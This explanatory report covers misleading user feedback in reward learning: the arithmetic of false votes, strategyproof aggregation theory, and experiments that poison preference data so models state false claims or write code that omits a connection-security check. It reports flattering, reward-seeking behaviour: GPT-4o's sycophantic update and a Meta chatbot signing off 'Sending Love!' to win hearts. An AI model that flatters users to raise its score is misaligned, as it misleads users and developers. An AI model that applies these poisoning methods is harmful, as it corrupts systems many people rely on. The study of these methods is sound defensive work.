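# Deliberately misleading user feedback and the robustness of learned reward signals

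## How people's feedback becomes a reward signal, and how it can be misled

Misleading feedback is a rating, comparison or click that a person gives an AI system knowing that it does not reflect their real judgement. Chatbots, coding assistants and recommenders (systems that choose which videos, songs or posts to show someone) learn partly from people's reactions to their output, so misleading feedback can change what the system does later for that person and sometimes for everyone else. People give it to keep a company from learning about them, to get better recommendations, to protest or to do damage.

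A rater is anyone whose feedback a developer uses for training, from a paid annotator with written guidelines to a user who taps a thumbs-up. The developer uses raters' feedback to build a reward signal, the score that the system is trained to increase, and misleading feedback works by shifting that score.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the rater states, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star rating, a written complaint, or a choice between two answers. Researchers often ask for choices because people can compare things they cannot measure. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives the example of car suspension. A person can easily say which of two settings is more comfortable, but nobody can write a formula for comfort.

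Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement. YouTube says its recommendations draw on which videos a person watches, ignores or dismisses and how much of each they watch, as well as explicit signals such as likes and survey responses. Searching, listening, skipping and saving all shape a Spotify listener's "taste profile". Makers of language models also use implicit feedback. The developers of the coding tool Cursor turned users' responses to its Composer model into reward signals, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could produce a new version as often as every five hours. They judged progress partly by whether the model's edits stayed in the user's code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

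Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%). A language model that read the tone of users' next messages found a signal on about 8% of turns, but its labels matched human ones only 75% of the time. Satisfied users give especially little feedback, since they often leave once they have what they came for. In the chat logs behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages.

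### From feedback to a trained system

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three stages of the standard method for training a language model on people's feedback. The developer first fine-tunes the language model on good examples of the task. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text very different from what raters saw.

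The middle stage needs a rule for turning votes into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. To train the reward model, the developer searches for the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable. For a single pair where a share p of the votes went to A, the solution is a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula has no term for who cast a vote or why, so a false vote counts as much as a sincere one.

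Meta has turned ordinary users' reactions into a reward signal and trained a chatbot on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji ("Love") that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. The team trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, using a million examples in which 10% of replies had one. They then trained a chatbot on that score together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% when the new score had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. Heavy weighting also produced a chatbot that signed off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect more hearts. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they filtered the reward model's data only lightly and relied on the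 safety score to limit bad behavior.

Other products give users' reactions less influence. For the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took their main reward from Bradley–Terry models fitted to trained annotators' comparisons. They found users' signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to select training examples. The effect of a false thumbs-up could therefore vary widely between products.

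Preference tuning means adjusting a model with people's comparisons or ratings. Two popular forms of it do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses an algebraic result about the best model under the three-stage recipe: an answer's reward can be calculated from how much more likely that model is to give the answer than the starting model was. DPO puts this ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

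Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) also does without pairs of answers. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named it after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Each training example is one answer labelled good or bad, which is what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button records. Training raises the implied reward of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, measured against a reference point that tracks how far the model as a whole has moved. A logistic curve flattens the effect at the extremes.

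DPO and KTO respond in opposite ways to a vote that contradicts the model's own preference. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks contrary to the vote, so a false vote against an answer the model rightly favours has a large effect. Under KTO, an example's effect fades towards zero as its implied reward becomes extreme, so training largely ignores a "bad" label on an answer the model strongly favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a defence against mislabelled data, but admit that KTO may also ignore correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn. The defence probably works better against accidental mislabelling than against deliberate deception, since false votes on answers about which the model is undecided keep their full effect.

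### Honest error and honest disagreement

Feedback is misleading when the rater knows it is false. A lot of wrong, harmful or contradictory feedback doesn't meet that test. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) make the same distinction in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, separating random noise, which comes from annotation errors and limited expertise, from labels that someone reverses on purpose to steer the model.

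Feedback can be sincere and still be unhelpful for answering other users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort corrective feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all future users who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications.

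Honest feedback can also make a whole system behave worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) names a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user praises a chatbot for replies that broke its safety limits. That praise was harmful even though the user may well have meant it.

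Missing feedback is just as hard to interpret. Participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described giving up on feedback once the system had got basic things wrong more than twice. In the log, this fatigue looks the same as a deliberate refusal to give feedback.

Results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that developers should be cautious about using an automated judge to catch lying raters. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, then selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. Asked to choose the better revision, a strong language model chose the repaired one in 34% of cases when a large model did the revising and 54% when a small one did. A filter that relied on such a judge would discard a good deal of honest feedback along with the false.

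### Aims and forms of misleading feedback

Raters who do mislead have four main aims, and one act can serve several of them. Some want privacy, so they add false or irrelevant signals to limit what a system learns about them. This is called obfuscation, and some browser tools automate it. Others want better results for themselves. For example, a listener who wants more jazz gives a thumbs-down to every pop song, including the ones they enjoy. This is strategic misreporting, and economists call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by it. Protesters want the developer or the public to notice a grievance, and may join with other users to change what the system learns, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Finally, some raters want to do harm, for instance by teaching a chatbot a false claim about a rival company. Security researchers use the word poisoning for any corruption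 of training data that aims to change a model, whatever the motive.

The same aims can take quite different forms in the data:

- Random noise: the rater answers without regard to the output, as if by tossing a coin.
- Label flips: the rater reports the opposite of what they think, so that the record shows the worse of two answers as the preferred one.
- Exaggeration: the rater keeps to the right side but overstates the strength, giving one star where they mean three. A plain choice between A and B leaves no room for this.
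- One-sided voting: the rater always backs the same side, whatever they think of the particular answer.
- False accounts: one person poses as many raters, which multiplies any of the other forms.
- Withholding: the rater keeps back feedback that they would honestly have given.

The effect of withholding feedback depends on how the developer records missing feedback. In Meta's heart data, a reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so a user who stopped sending hearts was in effect voting against the replies they liked. In the simplified version of DPO that Yang and colleagues analyse, a flipped label has a larger effect when the two answers' features differ more, so a rater who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than one who flips at random.

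### A worked example

If 80% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of A. If a fifth of the raters (the corrupted share) have the same tastes as everyone else but answer at random, A's share of the vote becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%, and the gap falls to about 1.05.

| What 20% of raters do | Votes for A | Learned reward gap | Corrupted share that forces a tie |
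|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 80% | 1.39 | none |
| Answer at random | 74% | 1.05 | 100% |
| Flip their answers | 68% | 0.75 | 50% |
| Always vote for B | 64% | 0.58 | 37.5% |

Random answers weaken the ranking but cannot reverse it, because even if every rater answered at random, the expected result would be a tie. One-sided voters reverse it once they exceed 37.5% of raters. Flippers must exceed half, because flippers who prefer B vote for A. The effect also depends on which raters flip. If all the flippers prefer A, the gap falls to 0.41 when they make up 20% of raters, and the result is a tie at 30%.

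When honest raters mostly agree, as they do here, the result is fairly hard to manipulate. But if only 55% of honest raters prefer A, raters who always vote for B can force a tie if they make up about 9% of all raters.

A smaller gap may hardly change what the trained system does until the ranking of A and B reverses. In the theory behind DPO, the odds of the model giving A rather than B are its starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out undecided, training on honest raters makes it favour A by about a million to one. If 20% of raters always vote for B, it still favours A by about 315 to one, and no user would notice the difference. If 45% do, it favours B by about 11 to one.

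A small group usually cannot corrupt 37.5% of the ratings from all of a large product's users. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, list the pooling of many users' ratings among the reasons developers have considered such feedback safe. But the group only needs to reach that share among the people who rate the answers it is targeting. Suppose a chatbot with ten million users gives 10,000 answers a month about a rare disease. At the rate Nam and colleagues measured, 60 of those answers draw a rating. If the 60 honest ratings split 48 to 12, then 36 false votes for the smaller side produce a tie, and 61 such voters, about six in every million users, outnumber the honest raters. This arithmetic is only a rough guide because it treats one question in isolation. A real reward model also generalises from related topics, which may dilute the false votes or spread their effect.

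Those 61 voters might work for a drug company that wants to suppress a true warning. They might instead be patients who vote down every answer about the disease, including good ones, until the developer corrects the bad ones. The patients could also be seen as attacking the system, or as exercising a kind of oversight that nobody else has offered them.

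## Theory: when raters gain by misreporting

Raters who wish no one harm can still gain from false feedback if they want different things from a system that a developer trains for all of them. Suppose five raters are choosing how formal a chatbot should be, and their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average of their reports, honest reports produce a level of 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise the average to 7.4 by reporting 20, or to exactly 8 by reporting 23.

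The other raters can do this too. Suppose the scale runs only from 0 to 10, and all five adjust their reports until nobody can do better by changing theirs. The raters who want 2 and 4 both report 0, those who want 6 and 8 both report 10, and the one who wants 5 reports 5. The average is back at 5 because the example is symmetric, but the developer can no longer tell someone who wants 6 from someone who wants 8.

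### Medians, menus and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The developer could instead use the median, the middle report in order of size. If the last rater reports 20 rather than 8, the median stays at 5. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would make the chatbot less formal when they want it more formal.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) adapt a 1990 result that explains the difference between the median and the average. A method is strategyproof exactly when the other raters' reports determine a menu of results that a rater can get, and an honest report selects that rater's favourite from the menu. Under the median, if the other four raters report 2, 4, 5 and 6, the fifth rater's menu is every level from 4 to 5. An honest report of 8 selects 5, the best on the menu.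 Under the average, the fifth rater can get any level, including 8, but not 8 by honestly reporting 8.

The median works here because each rater has one ideal level and likes a result less the further it lies from that level on either side. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed why some such limit on preferences is needed. Their theorem covers every voting rule that picks one winner from at least three possible winners and lets voters rank the candidates in any order. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets their first choice, whatever the others want, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. With only two candidates, a simple majority vote avoids the problem, since a false vote can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

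### Why standard preference learning rewards misreporting

Raters usually choose between two answers at a time, but this differs from the safe two-candidate case because a reward model puts many answers on one scale, so a vote about one pair can change the ranking of another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters have different tastes and the reward model has no information about who cast which vote, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. This happens because the best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each answer as it actually had, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score.

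Suppose 100 raters compare every pair among answers A, B and C. 51 of them like A best, then B, then C, and the other 49 like B best, then A, then C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins 51% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 75.5%. B averages 74.5%, so A comes first. If three of B's supporters falsely vote for C over A, A's average drops to 74% and B comes first.

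Those three raters lied only about A and C, a pair whose result was never in doubt. Their votes on A and B were honest, so a developer who checked those votes would find nothing wrong. In the previous section's worked example, by contrast, voters could reverse the ranking of a pair only by outvoting the honest majority on that pair.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. A developer may collect only one pair of answers for each prompt, so there is no third answer to the same prompt. A false vote could then help B against A only through how the reward model generalises from one prompt to another, which a rater would find much harder to predict.

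Some raters with a motive to lie have a fair complaint. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on getting into college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Because votes don't record how much each user cares, training on them teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer ones badly. A poorer student could therefore have good reason to vote against whatever competes with the grant for space, even content they find useful.

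Numerical ratings would let that student express how much the grant matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to such ratings by least squares recovers each answer's average benefit across users. The developer would learn how strongly raters feel, but raters would have a new reason to exaggerate, because averages are easy to manipulate, as the rater who reported 20 showed.

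### One strategic rater among many

Some newer methods estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether this removes the incentive to lie. In their model, each answer has d numerical features, such as its length or level of technical detail. Each of k raters has a private weight for each feature, and a rater's reward from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. The developer gives each rater n pairs of answers to compare. An honest rater votes as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from their true weights, and a strategic one votes as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise average welfare, the mean of the raters' true rewards from the trained system.

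The paper's simplest example has two raters, two possible answers and two features, which we can call technical detail and plain wording. Answer A scores 1/2 on each feature, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on plain wording. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about plain wording. A method called Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the answer with the highest total reward. If both raters are honest, it chooses A, which has a total of 1 against 3/4 for B, and each rater gets 1/2. But if the first rater votes as if plain wording were as bad as detail is good, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the method chooses B. The first rater then gets 3/4 and the second gets nothing.

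The same lie can defeat MaxMin-RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that protects whichever rater is worst off. The first rater pretends to hate plain wording and so appears to be the one who needs protection from answer A.

A single strategic rater can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case with three features. Almost everyone values the first, the strategic rater benefits slightly from the second, and nobody cares about the third. Answer A is rich in the first feature, while answer B consists almost entirely of the third, with a trace of the second. By pretending to care enormously about the third feature, the strategic rater makes Pessimistic Social Welfare choose answer B, and average welfare falls almost to zero.

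This case requires the strategic rater's weight to be as large as everyone else's combined. If the developer rescaled each rater's weights to the same overall size, this construction would fail with three or more raters. Rescaling would not make the method strategyproof, though, because the first rater in the two-person example above would still gain from the same lie.

Raters can exaggerate in this way even though they only choose between two answers, because many choices together show how strongly a rater feels, even though a single choice cannot. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with a mild preference for technical answers will sometimes choose a plain one, while a rater with a strong preference hardly ever will. A rater with a mild preference can therefore exaggerate it by always choosing the technical answer.

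### The cost of a strategyproof method

A strategyproof method is one that never rewards lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters. This limit is 20% with five raters and 1% with a hundred, and more data does not raise it.

The proof treats training as an election in which each possible answer is a candidate. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either always pick one particular rater's favourite or always choose between the same two answers. In the first case, the favourite may be worth almost nothing to everyone else, while that rater's second choice is everyone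 else's favourite. The method then picks an answer worth about 1 in total when it could have picked one worth nearly k, the number of raters. In the second case, all the raters may find both answers nearly worthless.

Choosing the rater by lottery does not avoid the limit. Suppose each rater has a different favourite, which they value at 1 and nobody else likes, and all of them have the same second choice, which they value at almost 1. The lottery always picks one rater's favourite, with a total value of about 1 across all raters, and never picks the second choice that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite.

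These are unusual patterns of taste. If most raters want roughly the same thing, following one of them at random does little harm. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on learned voting rules and auctions, An and Du (2026) note more generally that worst-case results can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. They describe an alternative from auction design: search for the lie that would benefit a participant most, then train the method to make that benefit small. However, a poor search makes the method look safer than it is.

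Wojtowicz and colleagues study two strategyproof methods for systems that only choose between two options at a time. In the first, raters vote separately on each question and the developer counts only which side each rater is on, so exaggerating has no effect. The second is random dictatorship, the lottery described above. When all raters agree, both methods give them what they want. Finding the complete list of strategyproof methods remains an open problem.

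Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on pooled votes can act like random dictatorship if each rater is perfectly consistent and the same mix of raters labels every question. On average across questions, the trained model then gives people what a randomly chosen rater would have given them, and no rater gains by lying. But this model answers roughly in proportion to the votes, whereas developers usually train a chatbot to raise its score. With the penalty strength from the previous section's example (β = 0.1), a chatbot trained that way has a 98% chance of giving an answer that 60% of raters prefer. A narrow lead then decides what nearly every user sees, so the incentive to misreport that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified should return wherever many answers share one scale.

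### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a way around their own limit, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that makes a rater's recorded votes most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's votes.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the votes do not rule out. More votes make this range narrower.
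3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. Score each way that the system could behave by the lowest reward it might bring, given that range. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Train the system to behave in the way that has the highest such score.

The method requires that the developer be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle condition. The best system then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Because only the sign of the median matters, a rater who wants more detail cannot get it by pretending to want less, and exaggerating will not push the level past its maximum.

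If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a rater's best policy. In practice the developer estimates them from votes, and an estimate close to zero can end up with the wrong sign. That leaves some room for profitable lies, which Kleine Buening and colleagues limit with high probability:

gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The number κ is smaller when a rater's comparisons are informative about everything the developer might train the system to do. The most important part is the square root of d/n, so four times as many comparisons per rater halve the possible gain, and four times as many features double it.

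The method also loses some welfare when everyone is honest, because the median is not the average. The bound on this loss has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as more raters take part, while the second is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows with the number of raters. To keep the second part from growing when the number of raters doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. The true requirement may be lower, because this is an upper bound.

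### Testing the assumptions

The hyperrectangle condition is probably the hardest to meet. A chatbot can't be as brief as possible and as thorough as possible at the same time, and many other traits also conflict. When they do, a rater can manipulate even the median. Suppose three raters of answers A and B from the earlier example put weights of 2, 1 and 1 on detail and 0.9, 0.3 and 1 on plain wording. The medians are 1 and 0.9, which favour A. The first rater slightly prefers B and can make it win by pretending not to care about plain wording, which lowers the median weight on that trait to 0.3.

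A second assumption is that rewards are weighted sums of features that the developer knows in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who make a similar assumption, note that a longer list of features can capture more complicated tastes. In the median method, however, each added feature weakens the protection against lying. With ten features (d) and 1,000 comparisons per rater (n), √(d/n) is 0.1. With a thousand features, reaching 0.1 takes 100,000 comparisons per rater. A company could perhaps get a thousand comparisons from a paid annotator, but it is unlikely to get that many from an ordinary user. The Google developers Nam and colleagues studied averaged less than one rating each in nine weeks.

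The guarantee also requires every rater's comparisons to cover the whole range of what the system might learn to do. Theorists usually need data only about the best system, but here they also need data about bad ones, because a rater's lies could steer training toward any of them. Raters in the model cannot affect this coverage because the developer chooses what they compare, whereas chatbot users write their own prompts and so partly choose what they rate.

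The developer must also be able to tell when several accounts belong to the same rater. If the rater who wants a formality level of 8 opens two extra accounts, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8, and the median rises from 5 to 6. With four extra accounts, it reaches 8. The rater can report a true preference from every account and mislead the developer only about who controls them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness for one rater changing their report while the others' reports stay fixed, so their guarantee does not cover groups. Hervé Moulin's 1980 work established that the median is also safe against groups on a single scale like formality, but this does not hold with several features. Suppose Ana badly wants more detail, Ben more warmth and Chloe more humour, and each would mildly prefer less of the other two. Give each rater a weight of 3 on their own trait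 and −1 on the others, and let the developer set each trait anywhere from −1 to 1. If all three are honest, the median weight on every trait is −1, so the developer sets all three traits to their minimum and each rater gets a reward of −1. If Ana and Ben agree to report that they also want each other's trait, detail and warmth go to their maximum. Ana and Ben then get 3 each, and Chloe gets −5.

Such deals are fragile because if Ben secretly breaks his promise while Ana keeps hers, he gets 5 instead of 3. Groups whose members want the same change do not face this temptation, because nobody has to vote against their own wishes.

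The method can also fail people who have an unusually strong need. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their system approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens only if the middle rater's taste matches the average. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's users put a weight of −1 on Pell Grant information, and the other 20%, the poorer students, put a weight of 10 on it. The average is 1.2, so including the information would raise average welfare. But the median is −1 however many raters take part, so the method would leave the information out, and the poorer students could not change that by exaggerating.

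Experiments might show how much these problems matter in practice, but the preprint relies on proofs and includes none. The abstract that Kleine Buening and colleagues published later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, does not mention any either.

### What a strategic rater has to know

These theorems prove that a rater could gain by lying in at least one situation. They don't show how often raters are in such a situation, notice it, or act on it. Finding that out requires surveys and records of real incidents.

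Precise lies require information that most raters lack. To bring the average to exactly 8, the fifth rater had to know what the other four would report. The three supporters of B had to know that A was only just ahead and that C had no chance of winning. Ordinary chatbot users don't see other people's votes or the rule that turns votes into a training signal, and with millions of users, the effect of one person's lie may be too small to be worth the effort. A few dozen annotators on a specialised task, who may know one another's views, are better placed to lie precisely. Crude exaggeration requires much less knowledge. Someone who always finds a chatbot too wordy can guess that the average rater is more tolerant, and can safely overstate the complaint.

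The theorems also assume that each rater has a settled preference to report or misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) challenges this, arguing that annotators' answers often express no real preference. In experiments with two sets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with no view about two answers has no preference to misreport, and a proof that raters benefit from honesty doesn't help that rater decide how to vote. The theory may therefore fail to account for a large part of the error in real feedback.

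### Payments and weights based on accuracy

Developers can also try to give raters a reason to be honest without relying on the median, for example by using money. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, payment schemes for RLHF often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, under which each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others. In the two-person example, the first rater gained 1/4 by lying, and the second lost 1/2. If money and reward are in the same units, the first rater would pay 1/2 for a gain of 1/4 and would do better to be honest.

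Payments make most sense for people or firms that already have a financial relationship with the developer, such as contracted annotators or advertisers bidding for influence over a chatbot's output. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that work on incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. A user who volunteers a thumbs-down has no reason to accept a charge for it, and an anonymous user may have no account to charge or pay. Even with registered users, settling a payment for each query is costly, as *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) points out.

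Hao and Duan instead change raters' influence over time. In their example, a navigation service uses a language model to describe traffic, and in each round users report how likely they think it is that a certain road is congested. The service takes a weighted average of the reports, with equal weights at first, and uses the result to train the model by direct preference optimization. Later it learns whether the road was congested, for example from California's network of nearly 40,000 sensors in the road surface, and gives more weight to users whose reports were accurate. A user who wants influence in later rounds therefore does best by reporting honestly now.

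Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with listening to the most accurate user from the start. Under their method, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the limit on it falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Under the median, regret can grow in proportion to T, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate user, even when everyone is honest. The same is true of a common method that infers users' reliability statistically. Hao and Duan also report gains over such alternatives in fine-tuning experiments on real-world data, and they extend the method to cases where only one user gives feedback in each round.

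The method requires that the developer eventually learn the correct answer and that users have lasting identities. Feedback on a general chatbot usually lacks both. Hao and Duan acknowledge that answers cannot be checked this way in general crowdsourcing, such as the small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Sensors can measure congestion, but they cannot determine which of two condolence letters is better. And if accounts are free, a user who has lost influence by lying can open a new one. Hao and Duan also assume that users want lasting influence or payment for its own sake, so their proof does not cover someone who reports accurately for months to build up influence and then uses it for one important lie.

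*Users as Annotators* proposes a substitute for the missing correct answer. The developer answers the same prompt with two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to choose the better model's answer. This requires no payments or professional annotators, but it does require enough comparisons to judge each user. It could also penalise people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style. A strategic user who can tell which answer is better could also vote honestly on most topics to earn a high weight, and lie only on the few that matter to them.

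## Experiments that plant misleading feedback in language-model training

A rater who votes honestly on most topics and lies on a few succeeds only if those few lies change the model. Theory doesn't establish how many lies that takes, so researchers have planted false feedback in training data and compared the resulting models with models trained only on honest feedback. The share of corrupted data that produced a clear effect ranged from 0.3% to about a third, partly because the experiments gave the dishonest rater very different powers, from voting on replies like any other user to rewriting data at several stages of training.

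### A user who can only write prompts and vote

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues limited the rater to what an ordinary chatbot user can do, which is to write prompts and give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rater could not write the replies or change the training data, and so could reward only what the model already produced. To teach the model something new despite this limit, the team used prompts that made it state a false claim on some occasions and a harmless alternative on others, and the rater rewarded the false claim whenever it appeared. The model had to produce the claim sometimes so that the rater had something to reward, but if it always did so in response to these prompts, training would have little room to make the claim more frequent.

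The team used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The dishonest rater supplied 200 of these, or 10%. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on that dataset, so these 1,800 answers should have changed the model little.

The planted claims described invented animals. To test the model, the team asked about an animal without the special prompts and recorded whether the model gave a higher probability to a planted answer or a sound one. The planted answer had the higher probability on 5% of questions before training and 51% afterwards. The figure after training was 65% when the rater's prompts had also included the kind of question used in the test, and 97% when the rater could write planted answers directly into the training data.

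Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so a score of 51% means that training removed the model's strong lean towards the sound answer, and 65% means a moderate lean towards the false one. Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed around 60%, close to the 63% before training, so a developer who checked only such scores would probably have missed the change.

A second test used false financial headlines, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. Here the team varied the amounts of planted and ordinary feedback and ran each combination 240 times. With 250 to 1,000 planted examples, the model favoured the false headline 75–87% of the time. Ordinary feedback diluted the effect only slightly. With 1,000 planted examples, the figure was 85% alongside 2,000 ordinary examples and still 73% alongside 10,000. (The paper's later version gives the ratio of planted to ordinary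 examples in the last case as 1 to 100, but the first version's numbers make it 1 to 10.)

The rise in these percentages matters more than their final level, because the model already favoured the false headline about 34% of the time with no planted feedback. Hilel and colleagues attribute this high baseline to the tendency of small models to make things up. With 1,000 planted examples, the rise was 58 percentage points alongside 2,000 ordinary examples and 41 points alongside 10,000.

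They suggest that dilution works poorly because the planted examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary examples are about other topics and push it in unrelated directions. If so, the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the total. Collecting ten times as much feedback on cooking and coding would then do little to protect what a company's chatbot tells people about the Federal Reserve.

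### Favouring a claim and stating it

The two-answer test shows which of two sentences a model gives the higher probability, but the model may almost never write either one. Suppose it gives a planted claim a probability of 2%, the sound alternative 1%, and other replies the remaining 97%. The planted claim scores higher on the test, but only one user in fifty would see it.

When Hilel and colleagues let the model answer freely, most of the effect on factual claims disappeared. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10–40% of them from the dishonest rater, the model went back to what it would have written before. In a preliminary run where the dishonest rater supplied half of the 10,000 examples, an automated judge found the planted influence in 16% of the model's answers. One user of a large product is unlikely to supply that much of the feedback.

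The results were different for code, where the rater rewarded programs that left out a check protecting a connection from interception. After training with the standard 200 planted examples out of 2,000, the model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote freely. As the paper also suggests, this is probably because the model could already write the program both ways and training only had to make the insecure way more common, whereas asserting that an invented animal exists requires overriding what the model learned earlier. This is the most worrying result in the paper because it took few votes and appeared in the model's own output.

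*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap under DPO. In its experiment, 10% of the comparisons were planted and were meant to make models express a negative view of AI when certain subjects came up. The models learned to rate the planted answers above the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts, possibly because DPO rewards only the relative ranking of answers.

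The newer version of *LLM Hypnosis* also repeats the invented-animal experiment with DPO in place of KTO. The effect remained but was much smaller. Under DPO, the paper reports an effect of 11% on the two-answer test, relative to the model before training, and 5% in free answers. Under KTO, the two-answer score rose by 46 to 60 points. Hilel and colleagues write in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that the effects persist under both methods, but the paper is generous in calling them comparable.

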